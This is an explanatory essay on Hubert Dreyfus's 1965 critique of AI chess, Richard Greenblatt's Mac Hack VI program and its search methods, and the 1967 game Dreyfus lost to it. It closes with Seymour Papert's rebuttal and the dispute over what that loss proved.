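# Hubert Dreyfus's 1967 chess loss to Mac Hack VI and its use in disputes over AI predictions

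## What did Dreyfus claim about computer chess in 1965?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and one of the first academic critics of artificial intelligence. In 1967, while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he lost a game of chess to Mac Hack VI, a program written at MIT by Richard Greenblatt. Some have since argued that Dreyfus had said computers could not play chess and that the loss proved him wrong. His defenders answer that he had only described the programs of the day. Both sides cite his 1965 paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

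The paper grew out of an informal talk that Dreyfus gave at RAND in August 1964. According to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND had hired him thinking he was an impartial critic. Dreyfus instead attacked the foundations of the field. Armer delayed publication, then decided that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress the paper. RAND issued it in December 1965, with a notice on the first page that the views were the author's own.

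The title refers to a comparison in the paper's closing pages. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and that success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for several hundred years. Dreyfus thought AI researchers were making the same mistake. In one branch of the field after another, he found "early, dramatic success" followed by diminishing returns (p. 16). Chess was his main example. He thought the story of computer chess could serve as a model for studying how the field produced "intellectual smog" (p. 5).

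### Simon's prediction

Dreyfus criticized a forecast by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics. Simon gave it on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and published the text with his colleague Allen Newell as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same period, he expected computers to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and to write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon later confirmed the place and the publication in an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, *citation needed for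 your prediction about chess* (1998).

The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that the forecasts rested on a claim about method. Computers had so far handled problems for which someone already had a workable step-by-step procedure. Simon and Newell believed that computers could now attack the rest with heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use. Simon admitted that successful programs of this sort were "still very few", and about chess he reported only that several computers knew "the rudiments" of the game. His own evidence suggested that computers were still very far from the world championship forecast for them within ten years.

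Another critic connected with RAND, the staff mathematician Richard Bellman, objected before Dreyfus did, writing to the journal within months. Bellman's *Letter to the Editor---On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958) offers would-be prophets a mocking "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." In their *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarized Bellman's view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". In 1965, Dreyfus quoted all four forecasts in full and said he hoped AI researchers would meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality" (p. 4).

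### Why a program cannot search all of chess

A program can choose a chess move by looking ahead. It builds a search tree of its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, on the assumption that each side will pick its best move.

A complete search of the tree of possible chess moves is infeasible because the number of lines of play grows exponentially with each further move. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT who wrote a hostile reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position. A move and a reply then give 900 lines of play, and three moves by each side give 30⁶, or 729 million. Papert's figure for checkers was 7 legal moves, so the same look-ahead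 gives 7⁶, or 117,649 lines.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the engineer Claude Shannon had distinguished a program that searches every move to a limited depth from one that searches only selected moves. The second kind needs heuristics to choose them. If a rule keeps six moves out of thirty at each turn, the 729 million lines shrink to 46,656, but the winning move may be among the twenty-four that the rule discards.

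Dreyfus wrote that every existing heuristic either excluded some possibly good moves or let the search tree grow explosively. His example was the queen sacrifice, which is nearly always a blunder but occasionally wins the game. Newell had proposed in 1955 that a machine should occasionally examine such sacrifices at random. Dreyfus replied that it should examine them in positions where a sacrifice would be relevant, and that nobody had found heuristics that could identify those positions (pp. 19–20).

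### The early programs and the ten-year-old

Dreyfus begins his history of computer chess in 1955, when Newell surveyed the problems that chess posed and suggested mechanisms so complicated that he could not predict whether they would work. The first program Dreyfus discusses came from a group at Los Alamos in 1956. It played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board, used no heuristics, and beat a beginner. The Bernstein program for the IBM 704 computer followed in 1957. It played on the full board and used heuristics to prune its search tree. In 1958 Newell, the programmer J. C. Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program. They wrote that it was good in the opening but "not yet fully debugged", so they could not say much about its behaviour.

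Dreyfus reported that this third program played five or six poor games, and that in its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice (p. 6). He did not name the child or give a source for the game. He objected more to the claims people were making about chess programs than to the defeat. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said there that machines were "already capable of a good game". Dreyfus accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent while such stories spread, a charge that Papert later disputed.

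A more recent program by Burton Bloom at MIT also played "a stupid game" (p. 10). Dreyfus concluded that the only visible improvement in nine years was that machines now played badly on a board of sixty-four squares instead of thirty-six. He could cite the programmers themselves on the low standard of play, since they had rated the Los Alamos, Bernstein and Newell–Shaw–Simon programs as about equal and "mediocre".

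Dreyfus's evidence came from four programs and a handful of games, a small sample from which to infer that a whole line of research had stalled. He was also slightly inconsistent about how weak the programs were. On page 6 he repeated the verdict that Bernstein's program had played two "passable amateur games", but four pages later he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess.

Jacob R. Brackman brought the child's victory to a much larger public in The New Yorker of June 11, 1966. The Afflictor blog post *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game* excerpts his piece at length. Brackman mentioned the thirty-five moves and the ten-year-old novice but left out the date and the bugs. He called the match the program's "latest recorded bout", so a reader could not tell that it was more than five years old. He also made Dreyfus's thesis more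 absolute. After listing Simon's four forecasts, he introduced Dreyfus's "lovely paper" as one "which says computers can't, and won't". An admirer had therefore put this version of Dreyfus's position in print before the game with Mac Hack VI.

### Counting out and zeroing in

Dreyfus also wanted to explain the failures. He started from a protocol, a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud, which Newell and Simon had published as support for their own theory. The player first notices that one of the opponent's rooks is undefended, and only then starts to calculate that if the bishop retreats after a pawn push, a queen check wins the rook.

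Dreyfus called the calculation "counting out" and granted that both people and machines do it. He asked how the player had come to notice the rook before counting out. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person examines fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, and this player still had many to examine after noticing the rook. Dreyfus thought the player could not have gone through the pieces and their possible defenders one by one. He argued that the player had "zeroed in" on a promising part of the board and started counting out from there (p. 21).

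A defender of heuristic search could reply that the player had counted out unconsciously and very fast. Dreyfus answered with a dilemma (p. 23). If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, why does the player stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously, instead of letting the best move pop into mind? If it is inadequate, what does the player gain from a conscious version of the same process? Dreyfus preferred the psychologist William James's idea of the "fringes of consciousness". We notice a ticking clock only when it stops, so we must have been marginally aware of it. Dreyfus argued that, similarly, cues from all over the board make one region look promising or dangerous without the player ever listing them.

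This is a persuasive description of skilled play, but the rook is a poor example of it. The opponent has at most sixteen pieces, and a program can check which ones lack a defender without looking ahead. Papert remarked that a program has to go through the pieces anyway to find its legal moves. Dreyfus's other examples are stronger, such as a player's feeling that the opponent "looks weak over here", which is hard to turn into a list of tests.

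A larger gap in Dreyfus's argument is that how people play chess does not establish what machines can do. He conceded on page 62 that nothing in the argument so far suggested that computers could not process the same information "in their own way". On the next page he asked whether speed and accuracy might let them "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant methods. He answered that only experiment could settle the question.

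### The circle in defining "danger"

The third part of the paper contains an argument meant to apply directly to machines (pp. 72–74). A heuristic program must score the positions it reaches, and it does so by combining separate measures, such as the balance of material. To keep the measures separate, the programmer must simplify. For example, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program calculated exchanges of pieces on a square by assuming "no indirect consequences", such as pins or discovered attacks.

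Dreyfus took up a remark by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an AI anthology, that a programmer would first have to define words like "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks it, what defends it, and whether capturing it would uncover a check or allow a forced mate. In a trade, it also depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and what stage the game has reached. The more exact the definition, the more of the board it must cover. The programmer must eventually define some of these other factors too, such as the possibility of a forced mate, but that requires knowing which pieces are in danger, so the definition becomes circular.

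Dreyfus concluded from this that a programmer could either break the circle by isolating each measure, which leads to crude play, or take every consequence into account, which leads to a program that loops and cannot play at all. He argued that people avoid this problem because they make "danger" only as precise as the decision requires, an ability he called ambiguity tolerance.

The weak point in Dreyfus's argument is the word "crude". Cutting the circle does not determine how well the program will play, since a programmer can cut it early or late and can also let the search play out a threat that the scoring rule misses. Dreyfus partly admitted this when he wrote on page 73 that it was "not clear" how complete the definition would have to be for a program to play "good or even mediocre chess". Without that threshold, the argument shows that a heuristic program must approximate, but not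 that the approximation must lose to an amateur or to anyone in particular.

### Checkers in Area III, chess in Area IV

Dreyfus summarized his conclusions in a table on page 76 that sorts intelligent activities into four areas. Area I covers simple association, such as a word game in which each player must name a country beginning with the last letter of the previous one. Area II covers activities without exact rules, including riddles and the everyday use of language. Area III, the simple-formal, contains games with exact rules that a machine can calculate completely, or at least far enough: nim, tic-tac-toe and checkers. Area IV, the complex-formal, contains chess, go and proof in those parts of mathematics that have no general decision procedure. The rules in this area are just as exact, but there are too many possibilities to enumerate. Dreyfus judged that digital computers could handle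 Areas I and III, that Area II was "totally intractable", and that Area IV was amenable "to only a small extent" (p. 77).

Dreyfus's claim about chess depends on the distinction between Areas III and IV, the least secure in his table. Nobody could enumerate checkers to the end in 1965 either, but Dreyfus put it in Area III because forced captures and blocked pieces let a program look as many as twenty moves ahead, and because Arthur Samuel had already written a good program, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion. Dreyfus allowed that the difference between the two areas "need not be absolute" (p. 79), then argued that a difference of degree "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind" (p. 81). Papert objected that it remained a difference of quantity. If Papert was right, faster computers could move the line between the areas, and a game's place in the table would depend on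 the machines available as much as on the nature of the game.

### From status report to forecast

The paper's claims about chess vary considerably in strength. Some describe what programs could do in 1965. Others are forecasts, or limits that Dreyfus expected to hold for every digital computer.

| Page | Statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | "no chess program can play even amateur chess" | Status report |
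| 64 | Only experiment can show how far faster machines and better heuristics will go, but the boundary "may be near" | Hedged forecast |
| 68 | For chess, the objection on page 67 is "only a practical" one | Softening of a limit |
| 77 | Area IV is open to digital computers "to only a small extent" | Limit of degree |
| 84 | Current difficulties suggest that the boundary "is near" | Forecast |
| iii | "Significant developments" in Areas II and IV must await an entirely different sort of computer | Forecast |
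| 67 | "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot" | Permanent limit |

The sentence on page 67 is the most sweeping, but Dreyfus qualified it within a page. He reasoned that because heuristics discard some lines, there will always be positions in which the winning combination lies in a line the machine has discarded. He then granted that in a finite game like chess, a machine could in principle calculate everything, or could sample the discarded moves at random. Even without this qualification, the claim is compatible with a very strong program, because Dreyfus said only that people would win some games, without specifying how many or which people.

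The forecasts on pages iii and 84 are harder to reconcile with the view that Dreyfus merely described existing programs. He wrote that the limit for digital computers "may be near" on page 64 and "is near" on page 84, and added that to remain optimistic "borders on self-delusion". He gave no date or playing strength for this limit, so a reader cannot tell how good a program would have to be to cross it. But these are still predictions, and Dreyfus based them partly on the status report on page 10, citing the poor play of 1965 as a sign that digital computers were approaching a limit.

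But Dreyfus did not write in the paper that a computer could not beat a child, an amateur, or himself. He reported only that the ten-year-old won one game against one faulty program. The opening pages may have encouraged a broader reading. In them, he set aside grand questions about robots and love and asked how far a computer could manage the simple intelligent behaviour "characteristic of children and sometimes animals", listing game playing as the first example (p. 2).

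Dreyfus thought computers could help people play strong chess. On page 82, he wrote that a player who could zero in on an interesting area of the board and then have a computer count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent". He thought the computer could also help in certain parts of the endgame. He recommended the same division of labour for problem solving and translation, and believed the future, in the short run, lay in such partnerships.

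## How did Mac Hack VI work, and how did it beat Dreyfus?

Richard Greenblatt grew up in Columbia, Missouri, where he held his own at chess against university students. He came to MIT in 1962, grew more interested in computers than in his courses, and dropped out. He then returned to write system software for the artificial intelligence group at Project MAC, a large computing research programme at MIT. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalled visiting Stanford during a computer conference and finding printouts from a match between a Soviet program and one that Alan Kotok had developed as a student at MIT. Greenblatt set up the positions on a board and was "just horrified by the play". Within a few weeks of returning to MIT, he had his own program playing chess.

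Greenblatt remembered the trip as taking place in 1965, but *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, 1967) dates the start of work to mid-November 1966. The later date is more likely because Greenblatt also recalled entering his first tournament about six weeks after the trip, and that tournament took place in January 1967.

In *MacHack Attack* (2008), Bill Wall credits Donald Eastlake with helping to write the program. Wall says Greenblatt's adviser Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, tried to talk him out of the project because he saw little hope of progress in chess. Wall also writes that Greenblatt added fifty heuristics to Kotok's program, but Greenblatt denied building on Kotok's work. He said he had seen only the printed analysis and wrote his own program from scratch.

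The program ran on a PDP-6, a room-sized computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The "VI" in its name comes from the computer's model number, and "Mac" comes from Project MAC. Greenblatt estimated that the machine took about ten microseconds per instruction, or roughly 100,000 instructions a second. CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history that draws on 2020 interviews with Greenblatt, reports that the computer had only 16K of memory during the first two tournaments and that the program filled nearly all of it.

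### Choosing which moves to search

At the start of a game, Mac Hack VI followed an opening book, a stored collection of good early moves. Larry Kaufman, an MIT student and one of the strongest young players in the country, compiled it. Greenblatt thought it held 8,000 to 10,000 moves and usually lasted six or seven moves into a game. Kaufman chose the openings partly to suit the program, favouring unbalanced ones that led to open positions, where pieces attack each other directly. The program handled these better than blocked positions that called for slow manoeuvring.

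Once the opponent left the book, the program listed its legal moves and ranked them with a plausible-move generator. To rank them, it kept track of which pieces attacked each square and which pieces could not move without exposing another. It also estimated who would come out ahead if both sides kept capturing on a square. At each level of the search tree, the program searched only the moves near the top of the ranking.

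Greenblatt read the tournament settings from an old listing during his 2005 interview. The program kept 15 moves at the first level, 15 replies at the second, then 9, 9 and 7. This gives

15 × 15 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 127,575 lines of play.

With 30 moves at each of five levels, there would be 24.3 million lines (30⁵). The selection therefore cut the tree by a factor of about 190, though the real count varied because the program also considered captures outside the quota.

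Greenblatt thought these widths were the main improvement over Kotok's program, which he remembered as keeping 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 moves. With those settings, the program looked eight levels ahead but examined only 576 lines. At the last two levels, it relied entirely on its first guess about the best move, and Greenblatt called the result "almost pure noise". A program that compares several moves can correct a bad first guess. He told Kotok that the program would have played better by searching seven moves at each of just two levels.

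### Alpha-beta pruning

Even 127,575 lines were too many for a PDP-6 to search under tournament conditions. Greenblatt remembered a time limit of 40 or 45 moves in two hours, which allows about three minutes a move. Wall writes that the program evaluated about ten positions a second. At that speed, scoring the final position of every line would have taken more than three and a half hours.

Alpha-beta pruning solves much of this problem by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose a player has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers below are scores for the resulting positions, in pawns, from the player's point of view.

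| Player's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| B | −3 | skipped | skipped | −3 or worse |
| C | +1 | −1 | skipped | −1 or worse |

The opponent will answer A with the reply that leaves the player at 0. The player already loses three pawns after the first reply to B. The other two replies could only make B worse, so the program can reject B at once. It can reject C after two replies for the same reason. The program scores six positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move.

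The savings depend on examining good moves first. If the program had started with B, it would have had to examine all three replies. The plausible-move generator therefore helped both by limiting the number of moves and by ranking the promising ones first.

With perfect move ordering, the program would need to score only 1,079 of the 127,575 final positions. To prove that its chosen line guarantees a certain score, it must check one of its own moves at each turn against every reply, for a total of 15 × 9 = 135 lines. To prove that no other line does better, it must check all of its own moves against one good reply each, for a total of 15 × 9 × 7 = 945. One line belongs to both groups, so the total is 1,079. At ten positions a second, this takes under two minutes, which is how a five-level search could fit within the time limit, although real ordering is never perfect and the program also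 searched some lines more deeply.

Dreyfus's 1965 objection that heuristics discard good moves applied to the plausible-move generator, which can change the result of a search. It did not apply to alpha-beta pruning, which never changes the result.

### Scoring a position

A program that stops after exactly five levels can badly misjudge an exchange. If the last move it examines is a queen capturing a queen, it will count a queen as won, even if a pawn can recapture on the next move. Mac Hack VI therefore continued through captures and recaptures until the position settled, a method called quiescence search. It also looked further when the opponent threatened two pieces at once, since the player to move might be able to save only one. Sometimes it followed a long series of forced moves and then started another short search from the final position.

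A position usually looks better for the player who has just moved, so scores after an odd number of moves are not directly comparable with those after an even number. Greenblatt estimated the size of this difference and adjusted the scores of the final positions for it.

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, such as when a player advances a pawn and then brings out a knight, or does the reverse. Mac Hack VI stored positions it had already examined in a table, now called a transposition table, to reuse their scores. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's article *Mac Hack*, it was the first chess program to do this, and its table was 32K. That would not have fitted into the 16K memory used in the first two tournaments, so Greenblatt must have added the table, or at least enlarged it, later.

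### The tournament record

On January 21, 1967, members of the lab took a heavy teletype by taxi to the Young Men's Christian Union in Boston and connected it by telephone to the PDP-6. An operator typed in the opponent's moves and played the program's replies on a real board. The program entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship as "Robert Q". It lost to Carl Wagner, a national master, in 55 moves and finished with four losses and a draw.

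The blog post *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reprints tournament director Benjamin Landey's report from the February 1967 issue of Chess Life. Landey called the program "a beginner". He noted some "pretty combinations" (tactical sequences that win material or the game) but found it very weak in the endgame.

Its chess rating then rose quickly:

| Date | Figure | Type |
|---|---:|---|
| February 1967 | 1239 | Provisional rating after the first tournament |
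| June 1967 | 1338 | Provisional rating |
| Later in 1967 | 1493 | Provisional rating |
| End of 1968 | 1529 | Rating reported by Wall |

The June and later 1967 figures were based on only 10 to 24 games. Greenblatt also recalled a performance rating of about 1820, but that came from the program's best single tournament, so it overstates the program's usual strength.

Within a year, Mac Hack VI rose from the 1200 to 1399 rating class to the 1400 to 1599 class. Lawrence Krakauer, a member of the lab, describes players in the first class as strong social players and those in the second as average tournament players in his memoir *Mac Hack VI competes* (2010). T. A. Marsland, in *Computer Chess and Search*, judges the program better than all earlier programs and most casual players. It still had almost no chance against a master, since national masters were rated at least 2200 and Greenblatt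 himself thought a 400-point gap left the weaker player almost no hope.

Krakauer remembered an early game in which the opponent gave up two pieces and a pawn to draw the program's king into the middle of the board. The program was right to take the material, but it then kept bringing out its other pieces because its scoring did not penalize an exposed king. The opponent soon checkmated it. Greenblatt responded by adding a measure of king safety. The game gives some support to Dreyfus's 1965 argument that a programmer could not define "danger" completely. But Greenblatt could improve the program without a complete definition, by adding a rough measure after a loss and seeing whether the next game went better.

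The program won its first tournament game in the spring of 1967, against Landey, whose rating Wall gives as 1510. In the Boston Globe chess column *MacHack's Victim in Revenge*, Dondis (1969) described how the loss made Landey suddenly famous as the first person to lose to a computer. The Los Alamos program had beaten a beginner in 1956, so Landey was the first to lose to a computer in a tournament.

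The forum thread *even computers learnt from morphy* gives the final moves of a 21-move win by Mac Hack VI that matches the Landey game in length and opening. On move 20, the program's queen captured a knight and gave check. When the opponent's rook took the queen, it stopped guarding a square beside its own king, and the program moved a rook there for checkmate.

This was a queen sacrifice, the kind of move Dreyfus had used in 1965 to show the limits of heuristics. Krakauer recalled another, possibly from the same game, that the plausible-move generator had ranked last among the legal moves. The programmers could not understand why the program had searched it until Greenblatt realized that the move gave check and that the program examined every check. The program had found the sacrifice even though it could not recognize when a sacrifice might be relevant. The rule would not have helped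 with a sacrifice that was neither a check nor a capture, so it resolved only part of Dreyfus's objection.

### The game against Dreyfus

Accounts differ on who arranged the game. Greenblatt said that Gerald Sussman, a member of the lab and later an MIT professor, brought Dreyfus over and suggested a friendly game. Wall describes a challenge from several students and professors, organized by Seymour Papert. These versions could both be partly true, but Greenblatt said in a 1992 interview, quoted on the Chessgames.com page *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, that he had not been present at the game.

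The date is also uncertain. Wolfram dates the game to September 22, 1967, in an online demonstration of chess software, but gives no source. Greenblatt places it before Kaufman and the other strong student players began visiting the lab, which would mean before the January tournament. Papert wrote in January 1968 that Dreyfus had lost while his paper "was in press". If Papert meant Dreyfus's September 1967 article in the Review of Metaphysics, the game probably took place before September 22.

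The date of the game affects how strong Dreyfus's opponent was, because Greenblatt revised the program constantly, sometimes between rounds of the same tournament. In an early game, Dreyfus would have faced the version that Landey called a beginner. By September, the program was much closer to an average tournament player.

Chessgames.com lists Dreyfus as White and records that he lost in 37 moves. The game began with the Giuoco Piano, one of the oldest chess openings. In it, both players advance the pawn in front of the king, bring out a knight, and aim a bishop at the weakest square near the enemy king.

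In Wall's account of the decisive part of the game, Dreyfus was already in trouble when he found a move that threatened to capture the program's queen, the most powerful piece on the board. The program's only escape was to keep giving check with that queen. A player in check must deal with the attack on the king immediately, so Dreyfus never had a free turn to carry out his threat.

The second turning point came when one of these checks also attacked Dreyfus's queen, a double attack called a fork. Dreyfus had to respond to the check, and the two sides exchanged queens. This removed his threat and left him with a losing position. The program eventually checkmated his king in the middle of the board, far from the pawns that normally protect it.

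The escape suited the program's strengths. Each check left Dreyfus few legal replies, so the program could easily search the line deeply, and its rule of examining every check would have kept the key moves in its search. A person might have panicked about the queen or overlooked one of the checks.

### How well did they play?

Papert wrote that the machine had "effortlessly defeated" Dreyfus. According to Wall, Herbert Simon watched the game and called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning weak players, but Wall gives no source for the quotation or for Simon's presence. Simon's description still fits the recorded moves better than Papert's, because the program nearly lost its queen and had only one way out. Papert was also writing a polemic against Dreyfus, while Simon, whom Dreyfus had criticized just as harshly, had no obvious reason to make the game sound closer than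 it was.

Dreyfus later called himself a rank amateur. Shortly after his death in 2017, a chess coach analysed the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*. The coach thought even that description was generous and judged Dreyfus "simply a beginner". Greenblatt remembered him as a weak player who thought he was much better than he was. Another academic, L. Stephen Coles, also lost to the program. The Chess Programming Wiki lists a letter he sent to Simon and Allen Newell in April 1967 after his defeat.

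One win shows that Mac Hack VI could beat an adult amateur, but it is weak evidence about which of the two was the better player. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent still scores about one point in every four games, so weaker players often win individual games. Dreyfus also had no known rating, so his loss is hard to use as a measure of the program's strength. The program's win over Landey is better evidence because he had a known rating, and its later ratings are stronger evidence than either win.

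## What did each side say the game proved?

After the game, the moves were printed in SIGART, the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on artificial intelligence. Papert wrote in January 1968 that the only comment printed with them was a phrase from page 10 of Dreyfus's 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Later accounts say the item had a mocking headline, but Papert is the better witness because he wrote soon afterwards and had no reason to leave out a joke at Dreyfus's expense.

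Dreyfus protested that the newsletter had misquoted him and that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. The full sentence supports him. It begins with "Still" and adds that the world championship tournament was only two years away. Dreyfus was comparing the programs of 1965 with Simon's forecast for 1967, and the newsletter cut the words that made this clear. Papert conceded in a note that "no program can" may mean either that no such program exists or that none is possible. He thought it unclear who had misread whom.

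It is less certain that the statement was true in 1965. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Alan Kotok's student program at MIT could beat amateurs by 1962, and Dreyfus had left it out of his history. But the museum doesn't name the amateurs or give their ratings, and Greenblatt was horrified by the program's play. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, likewise wrote that the earlier programs had played a reduced game, parts of a game, or a weak game overall, and considered Mac Hack VI the first to play "a creditable amateur tournament game". If Kuck was right, Dreyfus's status report was correct when he wrote it and out of date about a year later.

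### What Papert claimed for the game

Papert's memo, an unfinished draft, has the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by "Nor Can Dreyfus". Papert admitted that the second was a debating point and asked readers to forgive him for finding it irresistible. He wrote that he had arranged the game himself, which supports Wall's account of who organized it. The paper he described as in press at the time was "Phenomenology and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus's chapter in a 1967 collection, so the September 1967 article in the Review of Metaphysics does not help to date the game.

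Papert thought Dreyfus's loss had shattered the impression that computers were weak at chess. He also used it against Dreyfus's view that people have an open-ended flexibility that programs lack. Dreyfus had been free to do many things that the machine could not, and he lost anyway. Papert called this a counterexample to the idea that such freedom is enough to make people better than machines at a task. He added that other people's ability to beat the program did not matter.

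This is logically correct, and a single game is enough to show it. But Dreyfus had never claimed that every person would beat every program. His argument was about how skilled players find good moves, and a weak player's loss provides little evidence about that.

### Was it only a statement of fact?

Papert rejected the claim that the sentence about amateur chess implied nothing about the future. He asked whether Dreyfus would have written it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. The 1965 paper supports Papert's suspicion, because Dreyfus based his forecast of a "near" boundary partly on the poor play of existing programs. Dreyfus could fairly say that the sentence was true in 1965, but once it stopped being true, he lost some of his evidence for the forecast.

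Papert then pushed the point too far by treating two different kinds of claim as one. Dreyfus had written in the 1967 chapter that digital computers cannot exhibit intelligent behaviour. Papert asked whether, if a computer did so tomorrow, Dreyfus would say that this sentence, too, had been true at the time. But Dreyfus had openly presented that claim as a limit on a kind of machine, and Papert cites no attempt by him to defend it as a description of what computers could do when he wrote it.

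### Papert's dilemma

Dreyfus had written on page iii of his 1965 paper that "significant developments" in areas such as chess would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Mac Hack VI ran on an ordinary digital computer. Papert asked whether the program was a significant development, and argued that either answer would damage Dreyfus's position.

If Dreyfus answered no, he would have to say that decent tournament chess does not count because the program is not world champion or does not think like a person. Papert replied that not all AI researchers were trying to build something superhuman. Those who hoped only to match ordinary human competence could hardly be deluding themselves if a program had just matched it. The "near" boundary would also lie beyond the level of play most people ever reach.

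If Dreyfus answered yes, he would be admitting a mistake about chess. Papert thought anyone was entitled to a mistake, but this one seemed to come from Dreyfus's method of inferring a permanent limit from the failures of early programs. If the method had failed for chess, readers could not know whether to trust it for translation or pattern recognition.

The dilemma makes the word "near" hard to defend. Because Dreyfus had set no playing strength for the boundary, he could not show that Mac Hack VI had not crossed it. On page 77, he had allowed that digital computers could handle Area IV "to only a small extent", and he could have counted Mac Hack VI as part of that extent. He would then have had to say how much further programs could go.

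Papert was less fair about the charge of self-delusion. Dreyfus had directed it at people who thought early successes would lead smoothly to the whole range of human intelligence. Simon had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He had also forecast machines that could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Mac Hack played like an average tournament competitor, which did not vindicate either forecast.

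### Degree or kind?

Papert also attacked Dreyfus's distinction between checkers, in Area III, and chess, in Area IV. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves" (p. 19). Papert showed that this was implausible. Even with only five legal moves at each turn, fewer than his own estimate of seven, there are 5²⁰ lines of play, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined one line every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move.

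Dreyfus may have meant only that a program could sometimes follow a line that far. Papert accepted this as a possible reading but pointed out that chess also has long forced sequences, in which each player has few legal replies. That reading therefore removes the distinction between the two games. The sentence had already misled Huston Smith, an MIT philosopher who admired Dreyfus's work. He took it literally and repeated the mistake in a manuscript.

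Dreyfus also distinguished the two games by saying that a checkers program could manage by limiting its search, while a chess program had to prune it as well. Papert took "limiting" to mean stopping at a certain depth and "pruning" to mean discarding moves along the way. He replied that a program can mix the two. Greenblatt's program could be set to examine every legal move at the first few levels and use its plausible-move generator only after that.

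The balance depends on the computer. If Mac Hack VI had searched all 30 legal moves at the first two levels and kept its tournament settings for the other three, the total would have been

30 × 30 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 510,300 lines.

This is four times the 127,575 lines of the tournament settings. Ignoring savings from alpha-beta pruning, a computer four times as fast could consider every move at those two levels without taking longer. So Papert was right that more computing power gradually shifts a program from one method towards the other. Dreyfus had already allowed that the difference could be gradual in principle, so the objection mainly undermines his claim that it becomes a difference in kind in practice.

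Papert also objected to Dreyfus's standard of comparison. Dreyfus argued that a machine that leaves out some possibilities will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any fallible person will also sometimes do worse than another person. He said Dreyfus was comparing real programs with a human player who never overlooks anything, and he called this mistake the "superhuman human fallacy." The criticism fairly applies to the sentence on page 67 about games that people will always win.

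### The circle around "danger"

Papert dealt too quickly with Dreyfus's argument that a programmer cannot define "danger" without circularity. Dreyfus had first argued that language has a similar circularity (p. 72), because each word helps to fix the meaning of its context, so a program would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any. Papert answered that argument with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone gives x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Two things can therefore depend on each other and still have definite values.

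Papert answered the argument about "danger" by pointing to recursive definitions, in which a programmer defines something partly in terms of itself. For example, the factorial of a number is that number multiplied by the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of 0 is 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program needs the factorial of 2, then of 1, then of 0, where it stops. He thought a programmer would naturally define "danger" in the same way.

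This refutes the claim that such a definition must make a program loop forever. Mac Hack VI's quiescence search already did something similar with exchanges of pieces. But the factorial calculation ends in a few steps, while the full consequences of a threat in chess may not appear until the end of the game, so a chess program has to stop earlier and estimate them. Dreyfus had argued that a programmer who broke the circle would get crude play, and Papert's examples do not show how good the estimate can be. The program's results are better evidence of this than either man's argument.

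### Dreyfus's use of evidence

Papert accused Dreyfus of writing as though nothing had happened in computer chess since a child beat an unfinished program in 1960. This is unfair to the 1965 paper, which also discusses Burton Bloom's more recent program at MIT. Papert's stronger argument was that the early programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors. He suggested that Greenblatt's program might have been the first with few enough errors to show its real ability. If so, the earlier failures were poor evidence about the limits of digital computers.

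He also found that Dreyfus had quoted selectively. In 1965, Dreyfus reported Norbert Wiener's claim that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. In the next sentence, Wiener warned that when the machines went wrong, they would "commit absurdities". Dreyfus left out this warning in 1965 and again in his 1972 book.

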